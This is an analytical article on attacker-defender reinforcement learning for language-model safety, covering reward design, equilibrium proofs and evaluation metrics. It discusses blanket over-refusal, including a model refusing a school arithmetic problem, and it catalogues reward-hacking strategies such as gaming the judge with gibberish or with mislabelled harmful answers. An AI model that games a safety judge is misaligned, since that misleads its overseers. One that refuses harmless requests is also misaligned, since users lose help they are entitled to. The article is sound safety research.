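# Reward Design and Degenerate Outcomes in Attacker-Defender Training of Language Models

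## Attacker-defender training and how it is scored

Attacker-defender training is a method for making a language model safer. One model, the attacker, learns to write prompts that draw out harmful answers. Another, the defender, learns to resist those prompts and is the model people will eventually use. An automatic judge, which is a classifier or a language model, labels each exchange, and the labels are converted into a numerical reward for each model. Training updates both models using these rewards and repeats the process many thousands of times.

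The method grew out of red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults before others do. In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained one language model to red-team another, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. Attack and repair mostly remained separate steps. Developers collected prompts that broke a fixed model, fine-tuned the model on them, and waited for the next batch. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that this makes attackers overfit to an outdated defender, while defenders always lag behind new attacks. Their system, Self-RedTeam, trains the attacker and defender together. It is a good running example because its reward has few terms, each with a clear purpose.

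This reward gives each player only a number, with no example attack or answer to copy. If the number is high for the wrong reason, training reinforces the wrong behavior just as readily as the right one.

### One round

A round begins with a seed request, a short plain sentence asking for something harmful or harmless. Liu and colleagues draw 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half benign, from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection of safety prompts. Many benign seeds mimic the form of harmful ones. For example, a request for a program that deletes government files has a harmless counterpart, a request for one that reads public government files. Without such seeds, the defender could learn to refuse anything that looks odd.

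The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become stealthier but keep its intent, so that it draws a harmful answer from the defender. A benign seed should look suspicious but stay innocuous, so that it provokes a needless refusal. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed. Before producing its prompt or answer, each player writes out private reasoning that neither its opponent nor the judge of harm sees.

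Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights for both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role, while *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models.

Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard, an open classifier with 7 billion parameters, as its judge. WildGuard returns three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The reward depends only on these labels, the known type of the seed, and a mechanical formatting check, so it does not directly measure how clever an attack is or how useful an answer is.

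### The reward, term by term

Write $R_D$ for the defender's reward and $R_A$ for the attacker's. Then

$$R_D = H + F + T_D, \qquad R_A = -H - F + T_A + S.$$

$H$ is the response-harm term. It is $+r_{\text{harm}}$ if the judge labels the answer harmless and $-r_{\text{harm}}$ if it labels the answer harmful.

The refusal term $F$ has four cases. The defender gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. A prompt counts as harmful if the judge labels the attacker's rewrite harmful, regardless of the seed. Wen and colleagues use the same four cases but base them on whether the seed is harmful, so the two schemes differ when a rewrite is harmful and its seed is not, or the reverse.

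$T_D$ and $T_A$ are format terms. Each is $+r_{\text{format}}$ if a program can split the player's output into reasoning and answer, and $-r_{\text{format}}$ if it cannot. $S$ is the faithfulness term, which only the attacker receives. It is $+r_{\text{revision}}$ if the rewrite falls in the same class as the seed, harmful or benign, and $-r_{\text{revision}}$ if the class has flipped. Because $S$ compares only classes, a rewrite of a harmful seed that asks for an entirely different harmful thing still earns the full amount.

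Liu and colleagues give these sizes as symbols. A reader scoring by hand can set all four to 1 and assume that both players follow the format and the attacker stays faithful.

In the first example, the attacker disguises the harmful seed, the judge still labels the disguised prompt harmful, and the defender refuses. The defender scores 3, with +1 each for a harmless answer, an appropriate refusal and correct format. The attacker scores 0, with −1 each for harm and refusal and +1 each for format and faithfulness.

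In the benign seed example, the attacker makes the request for public files sound suspicious, the judge still labels it harmless, and the defender refuses. The defender gets +1 because a refusal does no harm, −1 for refusing a harmless prompt, and +1 for format, for a total of 1. The attacker gets −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. The other likely answers are scored the same way.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
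|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | 4 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | 2 |

Each row sums to 3. A game is zero-sum when one player's reward is exactly the other's loss. The harm and refusal terms fit that definition, and the format and faithfulness terms are added to them. As long as the players satisfy those added terms, the game differs from a zero-sum game only by a constant.

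The second row is a little surprising because a deflection, which answers a harmful request with related but harmless information, earns two points less than a flat refusal, although many users would prefer the deflection. The defender also loses more for a harmful answer, which scores four points below the best available score, than for a needless refusal, which scores two points below.

Other systems keep the same round but score it differently. Wen and colleagues omit the faithfulness term and give the attacker a format bonus plus the negative of the defender's reward. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains agents on multi-step tasks and scores the defender on safety plus utility. The attacker supplies the tasks and receives the negative of the defender's mean score over several attempts at the same task. *CHASE* (2026) multiplies the attacker's reward by zero whenever the defender refuses cleanly,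 on the argument that adding scores for bypass and fidelity to the original intent invites reward hacking. *GPT-Red* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label on the answer with a rubric score for how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one, which the attacker maximises and the defender minimises.

### From reward to update

In reinforcement learning on text, the model samples an output, the output receives a score, and the update makes the words of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable. Whether a score counts as high depends on a baseline, and the methods differ mainly in where that baseline comes from.

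GRPO, which Wen and colleagues use, finds it in a group. The defender writes several answers to the same prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the score used to update the model.

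Suppose the defender gives four answers to one harmful prompt: two refusals, a deflection and a harmful answer. The table above gives them rewards of 3, 3, 1 and −1, which average 1.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +0.9 for each refusal, −0.3 for the deflection and −1.5 for the harmful answer. The update therefore makes the deflection less likely, even though it is safe, because it scored below the average. If all four answers had been refusals, every difference from the average would have been zero and the rewards would have contributed nothing to the update.

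Self-RedTeam uses a related method, REINFORCE++, which compares each output with the whole batch. Liu and colleagues normalise the attacker's and the defender's scores separately, and report that this was particularly important for good performance. They update both roles in the same step. Wen and colleagues instead freeze the attacker and train the defender for a while, then swap.

Preference training needs no score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with the better one marked. The update raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse, measured against a frozen copy of the model. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Paulus and colleagues used a method of this kind in AdvGame (2025), with separate attacker and defender models that generate new pairs as they play.

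That frozen copy, usually the starting checkpoint, is the reference model, and score-based methods use it too. A KL penalty (Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) lowers the reward as the trained model's word probabilities move away from the reference model's. A coefficient, $\beta$, sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into strange language that earns high reward, but it also slows useful change.

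### How researchers measure the result

Reward during training is a poor measure of how well the finished defender performs, because it depends on how good the attacker was. Researchers therefore test the defender on fixed sets of prompts, and they need at least three kinds of metrics.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts whose answers a judge labels harmful. Liu and colleagues measure it on several collections, including 1,500 ready-made attacks from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark, and the adversarial harmful part of WildJailbreak. They keep that part for testing and take their seeds from the plain parts. Their main model's ASR on the adversarial harmful part fell from 0.991 to 0.240. The initial ASR was so high because they started with an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, which lacks the original's safety training.

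An ASR depends on the judge used to score it. For the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same part of WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues report an ASR of 0.864 and Wen and colleagues report 0.701. Wen and colleagues used a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, though other settings may also have differed. For Llama models, they copied Self-RedTeam's results from the original paper instead of re-running them, so that comparison should carry less weight than the Qwen one. Qwen3Guard had also supplied the training reward, so a defender that had learned which harmful responses it misses would look safe in the test as well. *DACE* (2026), a later system that also uses the same judge for training and testing, re-scores its models with two other judges and still outperforms MAGIC.

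Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that the defender answers. Two tests recur. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that sound unsafe and are not. The benign adversarial part of WildJailbreak has harmless requests in the elaborate dress of an attack. (Both papers label the WildJailbreak column "ASR" as well, with an arrow pointing up. In that column a high figure is good.)

The two tests can give very different results for the same model, so a model can look helpful if only one is reported. Wen and colleagues trained one defender on plain harmful prompts with no attacker. It complied with 99.6% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's benign ones. Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they tested LLM-LAT, a rival safeguarding method, on Llama 3.1 8B. That model complied with 82.4% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts but only 0.4% of XSTest's safe ones.

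The third kind of score measures general ability. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the defender's answers to everyday instructions against those of a strong reference model. It reports a win rate corrected for such judges' tendency to favour long answers. IFEval tests whether the defender follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

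Multiple-choice tests are rather insensitive to the side effects of this training. When Liu and colleagues trained on the game reward alone, the abliterated model's score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, stayed at 0.624, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 19.22% to 10.51% and its average answer on that test shrank to a quarter of its former length. Their main version adds supervised training on the starting model's own answers, which brings the win rate back up to 16.34%. The measured gain in safety is large, but this version complied with only 80.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, down from 99.2% before training, and 92.0% of XSTest's, down from 98.8%.

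### Winning wrongly, and standing still

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A degenerate outcome occurs when training settles into reward hacking, so that a player scores well without doing what was intended. The attacker and the defender can each do this in several ways.

| Player | Ways to score well without the intended behaviour |
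|---|---|
| Attacker | Draw out harmless answers that the judge mislabels as harmful |
| Attacker | Change the request, so that it no longer asks for what the seed asked for |
| Attacker | Put the harmful content in the prompt and ask only for a superficial change to it |
| Attacker | Write gibberish |
| Attacker | Repeat one trick that happens to work on the current defender |
| Defender | Refuse everything, benign requests included |
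| Defender | Answer evasively, without refusing and without helping |
| Defender | Give harmful answers that the judge mislabels as safe |
| Defender | Learn the current attacker's habits and little else |

Some of these have occurred in practice. *GPT-Red* filters out attacks of the third kind and prompts that do not resemble plausible user conversations. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a defence policy that trained only on adversarial prompts and learned to begin its answers to harmless prompts with a refusal. In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 70B refuses a school arithmetic problem about children following an ice cream truck, though it would otherwise have solved it.

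Only some of these outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, as the reward model measures safety, provided that a plain refusal counts as safe. The proof does not show that training will reach such an equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium can still produce a useless defender. If training used only harmful seeds under the rule of Wen and colleagues, which bases the refusal term on the seed, a defender that refused everything would get the maximum reward in every round and have nothing to gain by changing. The attacker would have nothing to gain either, because once its format was correct it would get the same reward whatever it wrote. Benign seeds break this equilibrium because refusing them lowers the defender's reward, which is one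 reason both teams make half their seeds benign.

Reward curves also go flat when training stalls, but in that case a better strategy exists and training has stopped finding it. This can happen when every output in a GRPO group earns the same reward, as with the four refusals above, or when the KL penalty exceeds the reward the next improvement would add. In Self-RedTeam's Llama runs, the attacker sometimes refused to write attacks, which is unlikely to be a best response to any defender.

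Flat curves therefore cannot show whether training has reached an equilibrium or stalled. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and treat their alternating updates as an approximation. They test attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improves early on and later finds fewer and fewer attacks that work, which they interpret as the game stabilising and reaching an equilibrium. They may be right, but the test includes only attackers from this training run, and an equilibrium requires that no attacker could do better. A harder test would be to train a new attacker from scratch against the frozen final defender. If the new attacker did better, the original training had stalled. If it didn't, that would be evidence of an equilibrium, but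 not proof, since the new attacker might have stalled too.

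## What the safety guarantee at equilibrium does and does not rule out

Liu and colleagues cite their proof of safety at a Nash equilibrium as a reason to train both players together. The value of this result depends on its assumptions. A defender that refuses every request satisfies the theorem as fully as an ideal one.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a simpler game than the one used in training. The attacker has no seed request and may send any prompt $y_A$. The defender answers with $y_D$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise this score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores 0 or more. A plain refusal scores exactly 0, because Liu and colleagues treat it as "safe but low-quality".

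Write $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ for the two players' strategies, $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ for the defender's average reward, and a star for a strategy at equilibrium. Theorem 1 is then

$$r(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A.$$

The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt $y^0$ still draws an unsafe answer.
2. An attacker that sent $y^0$ every time would hold the defender to an average of −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other attacker, so $V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \le -1$.
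3. Against that same attacker, a defender that refused everything would score 0.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to blanket refusal. At a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so $y^0$ cannot exist.

The result covers even prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because it could have sent them. This depends on the attacker being able to send any prompt. A trained attacker rewrites the seed it receives, in the kind of language that its starting model tends to produce. If it cannot produce a dangerous prompt this way, step 2 fails for that prompt.

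In the theorem, an answer counts as safe if the reward model labels it safe, so the theorem does not rule out a defender at equilibrium giving a harmful answer that the reward model labels harmless.

### Two defenders with the same score

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem and ask which defenders satisfy it. They describe two extremes, a defender that refuses everything and an "oracle" that gives every prompt its best possible answer, which is safe for a malicious prompt and fully helpful for any other.

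Three payoffs are enough to show the problem. The defender receives −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal, and +1 for a helpful answer to a benign prompt, and the attacker receives the negative of each.

| Defender | Score on a harmful prompt | Score on a benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle | 0 | +1 |
| Answers everything | −1 | +1 |

An attacker that sends only harmful prompts and a defender that refuses every prompt form a Nash equilibrium, for the same reasons as when training uses only harmful seeds. The defender can't improve its score because no answer to a harmful prompt beats a refusal, and the attacker gains nothing by changing its prompts because the defender scores 0 on all of them.

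If the oracle replaces the refuser, it also scores 0 on harmful prompts, and the attacker would only lose by sending it a benign one, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium too. Theorem 1 rules out only the defender in the bottom row. As long as the attacker sends nothing benign, the oracle and the refuser earn the same reward in every round, so the reward does not push training toward the oracle. Every defender between them, such as one that refuses a third of benign prompts, also earns that reward.

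La Malfa and colleagues state that the always-refuse equilibrium requires an attacker against which no defender can earn a positive average reward. The condition fails if even one prompt in a hundred is benign, because the defender in the example could then gain 0.01 by answering. The paper defends the condition by supposing that the attacker starts out specialised in harmful prompts and that training keeps it near that starting point. It also proves that if two attackers' prompt distributions differ by a total variation distance of $d$ (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts), the defender's average reward differs by at most $2d$. So when the attacker is almost purely harmful, a defender that always refuses has little to gain by changing. Any gain means that always refusing is no longer an equilibrium, but an incentive that small may not have much effect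 on training.

A later paper, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), drops the condition. It studies multi-turn conversations and shares two co-authors, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, with Self-RedTeam. Its safety game covers only malicious conversations, and the defender scores −1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for any other. Blanket refusal always earns the maximum score of 0, so it is optimal against every attacker.

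### What a fixed share of benign prompts changes

Now suppose that, in the same example, a fixed share $b$ of seed prompts is benign and the attacker's rewriting never changes a prompt's class. The blanket refuser still averages 0, the oracle averages $b$, and a defender that answers everything averages $b - (1-b) = 2b - 1$. When $b$ is one half, as in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the oracle averages 0.5 and the other two average 0. The blanket refuser can then gain 0.5 by answering benign prompts, so blanket refusal is no longer an equilibrium.

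The same change breaks the proof of Theorem 1 as written. Step 2 requires an attacker that always sends $y^0$, but this attacker must send benign prompts half the time. Step 3 requires a defender that refuses everything to score higher than the unsafe defender. But when half the prompts are benign, a defender that answers everything, including harmful requests, averages 0, and so does one that refuses everything. If more than half are benign, the defender that answers everything scores higher.

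Comparing the unsafe defender with the oracle repairs the argument, since the oracle averages 0.5. But the oracle has to recognise harmful prompts. A model that cannot tell harmful prompts from benign ones can only refuse everything, answer everything, or choose at random. At $b = 0.5$ these all earn the same average reward, and with fewer benign prompts, refusing everything is best. So benign prompts remove the always-refuse equilibrium only if the defender can distinguish them well enough that answering some prompts increases its reward.

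### The reward in use

The theorem gives every refusal a score of 0, but in the training reward, the score depends on what the defender refused. Leaving aside the format and faithfulness terms, Wen and colleagues use a size of 1.0 for the harm term and 0.5 for the refusal term.

| Defender's answer | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, but not a refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 |
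| Harmful | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The original proof still works for these numbers with a free attacker. Every harmful answer scores below 0 and every refusal scores above 0, so a defender that refuses everything would still beat one that the attacker can force to give a harmful answer. This requires the harm term to be larger than the refusal term. If both were 1, a harmful answer to a benign prompt would score −1 + 1 = 0, the same as refusing that prompt, so a score of 0 would no longer show that an answer was safe.

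The refusal term also weakens the objection from *The Attacker in the Mirror*. If the defender refused everything, an attacker free to choose its prompts would send only benign ones, because the defender would receive a reward of 0.5 on those and 1.5 on harmful ones. The defender would then do better by answering. Blanket refusal is therefore not an equilibrium of this game, even without a fixed share of benign prompts, as long as the attacker can send some. The objection is correct about the game in the theorem, but it does not apply directly to the reward that Self-RedTeam trains on.

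### A guarantee for each prompt

Wen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender's strategy to give the best possible response to each prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The attacker then chooses its prompts against that defender.

By their Theorem 3.2, if every prompt has some fallback answer, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0, then every answer the defender might give at equilibrium also scores at least 0. To prove this, fix a prompt and let $M$ be the highest score that any answer to it can earn. The defender can average $M$ by always giving a top-scoring answer. If it sometimes gave a lower-scoring one, its average would fall below $M$ and its strategy would not be a best response. So every answer it might give scores $M$, which is at least the fallback's score and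 therefore at least 0.

This matters because language models sample their answers at random. As Wen and colleagues point out, for a defender that randomises, Theorem 1 guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. The three-payoff example shows what can slip through. Let the attacker send only harmful prompts, all of which the defender refuses. On some benign prompt that never arrives, let the defender answer helpfully half the time and harmfully half the time. Its average there is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection excludes it, because the defender could average +1 on that prompt. (On the harmful prompts in the example the two theorems agree, since no answer scores above 0 and could make up for a harmful one.)

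In the example, subgame perfection excludes blanket refusal for the same reason. The defender must take the +1 on a benign prompt whether or not the attacker sends it. But this exclusion depends on the example's payoffs, which Theorem 3.2 does not require. The theorem also holds in a game where nothing scores above 0, and blanket refusal is subgame perfect in that game.

MAGIC's own reward has a further problem, because its refusal term depends on whether the seed is harmful or benign, and the defender never sees the seed. Suppose the attacker produces the same text equally often from harmful and benign seeds. With the columns of the table above now standing for the seed, a refusal averages 1.0, as does any harmless answer, helpful or evasive, while a harmful answer averages −1.0. Refusal is therefore a best response. If every prompt were like this, a defender that refused everything would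 be responding optimally to each one. Its score would depend only on the seed, so the attacker could not gain by writing anything else, and blanket refusal would remain an equilibrium even with half the seeds benign.

That is an extreme case, and an attacker that stays faithful to its seeds could hardly produce it throughout, but it shows where the theorem and the system differ. Theorem 3.2 treats the reward as a function of the prompt and the answer alone. With a hidden seed, the reward also depends on the seed, and a prompt does not begin a subgame in the technical sense, because a subgame requires the player to know everything that has happened so far. Self-RedTeam avoids this ambiguity because its judge labels the rewritten prompt, so each text has only one class, even if the judge gets it wrong.

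A proof that the game has only one equilibrium would settle which defender to expect. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) claims that AdvGame has only one, since its KL penalty gives each player a single best strategy. However, the paper writes the best defender as a function of the seed, its class and the prompt, while the deployed defender receives only the prompt. If two seeds can lead to the same prompt, the deployed defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker uses each seed, but the paper's argument treats the defender's problem as independent of the attacker.

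Subgame perfection also does not guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium. *DACE* adopts MAGIC's guarantee as an ideal but describes actual training as drifting away from it into local optima.

### "Must not refuse benign queries"

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues try to connect Theorem 1 to the reward they train on. They treat the additional requirements as limits on which strategies the players may use. Valid players must follow the format. A valid attacker must also "remain capable of producing benign prompts", and a valid defender "must not refuse benign queries". Because the payoff between valid players is still zero-sum, they conclude that the guarantee applies "verbatim".

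The conclusion may be right, but the proof does not carry over unchanged. Step 3 compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids because it includes refusing benign queries. An equilibrium of the restricted game requires only that neither player can gain by switching to another permitted strategy, so a forbidden strategy can score better without contradicting the equilibrium. Step 2 may have the same problem, since an attacker that sends one harmful prompt forever is arguably no longer producing benign ones.

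Repairing step 3 requires a permitted defender that is never unsafe. It would refuse every harmful prompt and give every benign prompt a harmless answer. Such a defender exists only if what it sees is enough to determine whether each prompt is harmful or benign, the model is capable of making that distinction, and every benign prompt has a harmless answer that is not a refusal. The repaired proof therefore assumes that the model could already behave almost as its developers want, whereas the original proof assumed only that it could refuse, which any model can do.

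The appendix then replaces the strict limits with penalties and argues that large enough penalties recover the restricted game. The penalties it lists are the format and faithfulness terms. The refusal term belongs to the zero-sum payoff, so increasing the penalties would not stop the defender from refusing benign queries. Liu and colleagues note that the defender's harmlessness rate settles near 100% in training, but a defender that refused every query would also reach that rate. Their compliance figures are better evidence against blanket refusal. The trained Qwen2.5-14B complied with 96.9% of WildJailbreak's benign adversarial prompts, compared with 99.2% before training.

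### When the prompt does not settle the matter

*Reflections and Fragments* gives a case where the missing assumption fails. La Malfa and colleagues define an ambiguous fragment as a prompt that looks innocuous by itself, needs a real answer when the conversation is benign, and completes a harmful project in a different conversation. A defender that sees only the current prompt must answer it with the same probability in both conversations. To be certain of preventing harm, it must set that probability to zero, which makes it useless in the benign conversation. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts does not solve this in general, because the detail that distinguishes the two conversations may have come earlier.

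Self-RedTeam's defender sees only one prompt, without any earlier conversation. When a request's danger depends on the asker's purpose, such a defender cannot both follow the rule against refusing benign queries and be certain of never helping with harm. This conflict is hidden during training because the judge assigns one label to the text, and the guarantee then holds relative to that label.

La Malfa and colleagues also work out what would be enough for a defender with a running memory of the conversation to be both safe and helpful:

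- The memory must never confuse a point where answering could lead to harm with one where it could not.
- Every benign request that needs an answer must come at a point where answering is safe.
- Refusing throughout must itself be safe.
- Benign requests that look the same to the defender must share at least one helpful answer.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Knowing that it is safe to answer does not tell the defender what to say.

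Small errors weaken the result only slightly. If the memory marks an unsafe point as safe at most 1% of the time, even in the worst case, the chance of failure over three turns is at most 3%. Marking safe points as unsafe reduces helpfulness roughly in proportion to how often it happens, provided helpfulness is summed over the turns.

Equilibrium alone cannot distinguish the oracle from the blanket refuser, so La Malfa and colleagues propose a different objective in *Reflections and Fragments*. Among defenders that never fail on malicious conversations, it selects the one that is most helpful in its worst benign case. A blanket refuser meets the safety requirement but ranks below any safe defender that is at least somewhat helpful in its worst benign case. Their experiments train on a judge's scores, and the resulting defenders fall between the oracle and the blanket refuser. On WildJailbreak's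 benign prompts, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for a Qwen3.6 model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for a Gemma 4 model, with large differences between the Gemma checkpoints.

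## Opposed rewards, separate rewards and shared weights

The second step in the proof of Theorem 1 works only if the rewards are opposed, as they are in a zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues argue that opposed rewards produce a weak defender. Their system, AdvGame, gives the two players separate rewards. It also gives them separate models, whereas Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles. The choice of rewards is independent of the choice to share weights, but the main comparison between the two systems changes both at once.

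### How gibberish can win

AdvGame's defender is meant to deflect harmful requests and comply with benign ones. For harmful seeds, the judge's instructions set a scale from 0 to 10, with 8 to 10 for an excellent deflection, 3 to 5 for a flat refusal, and 0 to 2 for an answer that complies with the harmful request or is unreadable.

If the attacker received the negative of this score, it would earn about as much for making the defender produce gibberish as for drawing out the harmful answer. Gibberish would also earn it a high reward on benign seeds, because gibberish doesn't comply with the request. Paulus and colleagues conclude that opposed rewards make the attacker's task too simple. An attacker that has learned to garble the defender's output gains little from finding prompts that draw out harmful answers, so the defender gets little practice against them.

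This claim is about training that has not reached equilibrium. At equilibrium, a defender able to answer every prompt legibly would do so, and the attacker would gain nothing by trying to garble its output. Paulus and colleagues expect training with opposed rewards to end far from equilibrium, but they report no AdvGame run with opposed rewards as evidence.

Their remedy is to swap the two criteria. On a harmful seed, the defender's reward depends on how well it deflects, and the attacker's on how fully the answer complies. On a benign seed, the defender's reward depends on compliance and the attacker's on deflection. The table below illustrates the effect on a harmful seed. The defender's scores are example values from the judge's bands, and the last column assumes a compliance judge that gives almost nothing for gibberish.

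| Answer to a harmful seed | Defender | Attacker, opposed rewards | Attacker, swapped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under opposed rewards, the attacker earns its highest reward whether the defender gives a harmful answer or gibberish. Swapping the criteria makes the harmful answer the only one of the two worth pursuing. The attacker then scores well when it gets the defender to treat a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful.

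In AdvGame's main versions, the judge only has to choose the better of two outputs. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed, and the defender writes two answers to each prompt. The judge uses the defender's criterion to pick the better answer to each prompt. It then uses the attacker's criterion to compare those two answers, and the prompt that produced the preferred answer wins. The attacker therefore trains against the defender's better answers, and Paulus and colleagues found that this produced a slightly better defender.

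Whether the gibberish objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its judge labels gibberish. Suppose all four reward sizes are 1, as in the earlier scoring examples. If the judge labels gibberish harmless and not a refusal, the attacker earns 2 on a harmful prompt, the same as for a deflection, and 0 on a harmless prompt. If the judge labels gibberish harmful, the attacker earns the maximum of 4 on a harmful prompt.

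There is some evidence that automatic scoring can count gibberish as a successful attack. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues report a training run of a 7B model that collapsed. The model's attack success rate (ASR) rose to between 0.81 and 1.00 on five sets of harmful prompts, but it complied with only 3.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. They describe a string of exclamation marks as the typical output after a collapse. These scores come from the final tests, which may count any output except a refusal as a success, so they don't show how the training judge would label the same output.

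The swap also leaves AdvGame's attacker with no incentive to find prompts that garble the defender's output, so the game does not train the defender to withstand them.

### The case for opposed rewards

Liu and colleagues justify opposed rewards mainly by the safety guarantee. Their proof does not hold with separate rewards, because a high attacker score no longer means a low defender score.

MAGIC also uses opposed rewards, but Wen and colleagues prove their stronger guarantee without using the attacker's reward, so the guarantee does not depend on the rewards being opposed. The theory therefore favours opposed rewards only if one relies on an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

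A more practical argument for opposed rewards is that developers don't have to list each of the defender's weaknesses, because the attacker is rewarded for anything that lowers the defender's score, including needless refusals. With separate rewards, the attacker learns to pursue only what its own reward specifies, so AdvGame's developers had to specify deflection of benign requests as a target. Opposed rewards also mean that, at equilibrium, the defender has the best possible worst-case average score, which training against an attacker with other goals does not guarantee. However, someone trying to misuse a deployed model usually wants a harmful answer, and AdvGame's attacker is closer to that person than an attacker rewarded equally for eliciting gibberish.

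Experiments support training the attacker alongside the defender, but they don't show that either kind of reward is better. With opposed rewards, Liu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-14B defender had an attack success rate of 37.2% on WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, compared with 50.5% when the defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. With separate rewards, Paulus and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B defender had a rate of 8.5% on prompts of the same kind, compared with 16.6% when the attacker learned only the output format.

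### The nearest comparison

The closest test of AdvGame's changes compares Self-RedTeam with AdvGame-GRPO, a version of AdvGame that uses scores instead of pairwise choices. Paulus and colleagues describe AdvGame-GRPO as the most similar of their algorithms to Self-RedTeam, with separate rewards and weights as the major differences. They tested both on Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge. WildGuardTest is another collection of harmful prompts. All figures are percentages.

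| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial, ASR | 31.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial, ASR | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial, ASR | 38.6 | 22.0 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench, plain, ASR | 11.9 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| WildGuardTest, plain, ASR | 3.9 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| WildJailbreak, benign compliance | 100.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 |

AdvGame-GRPO does better on disguised requests, slightly on HarmBench and by a large margin on the other two collections. It does worse on plain harmful requests, and it is less safe than the original model on WildGuardTest's plain prompts. It also refuses more benign prompts.

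Results are also mixed for attacks adapted to each defender. PAIR and TAP, which repeatedly revise readable prompts, succeed less often against AdvGame-GRPO (15.0% and 18.1%) than against Self-RedTeam (37.2% and 40.3%). GCG, which uses the target's weights to search for strings that are often unreadable, succeeds more often against AdvGame-GRPO (32.9%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%).

On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame-GRPO has a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than Self-RedTeam (1.5% versus 11.5%), but it also complies with fewer benign prompts (45.6% versus 72.8%). Some of its apparent safety on Llama may therefore come from treating too many requests as harmful.

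The comparison between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam can't show whether the reward or the weight sharing was responsible for the results, because the methods differ in both. They also use different reinforcement learning algorithms and judges. AdvGame's judge is a general language model with a grading scale, while Self-RedTeam's is a classifier with three labels. On harmful requests, AdvGame-GRPO aims for deflection and Self-RedTeam rewards refusal. Self-RedTeam's defender also writes private reasoning before it answers, while AdvGame's uses the model's ordinary format.

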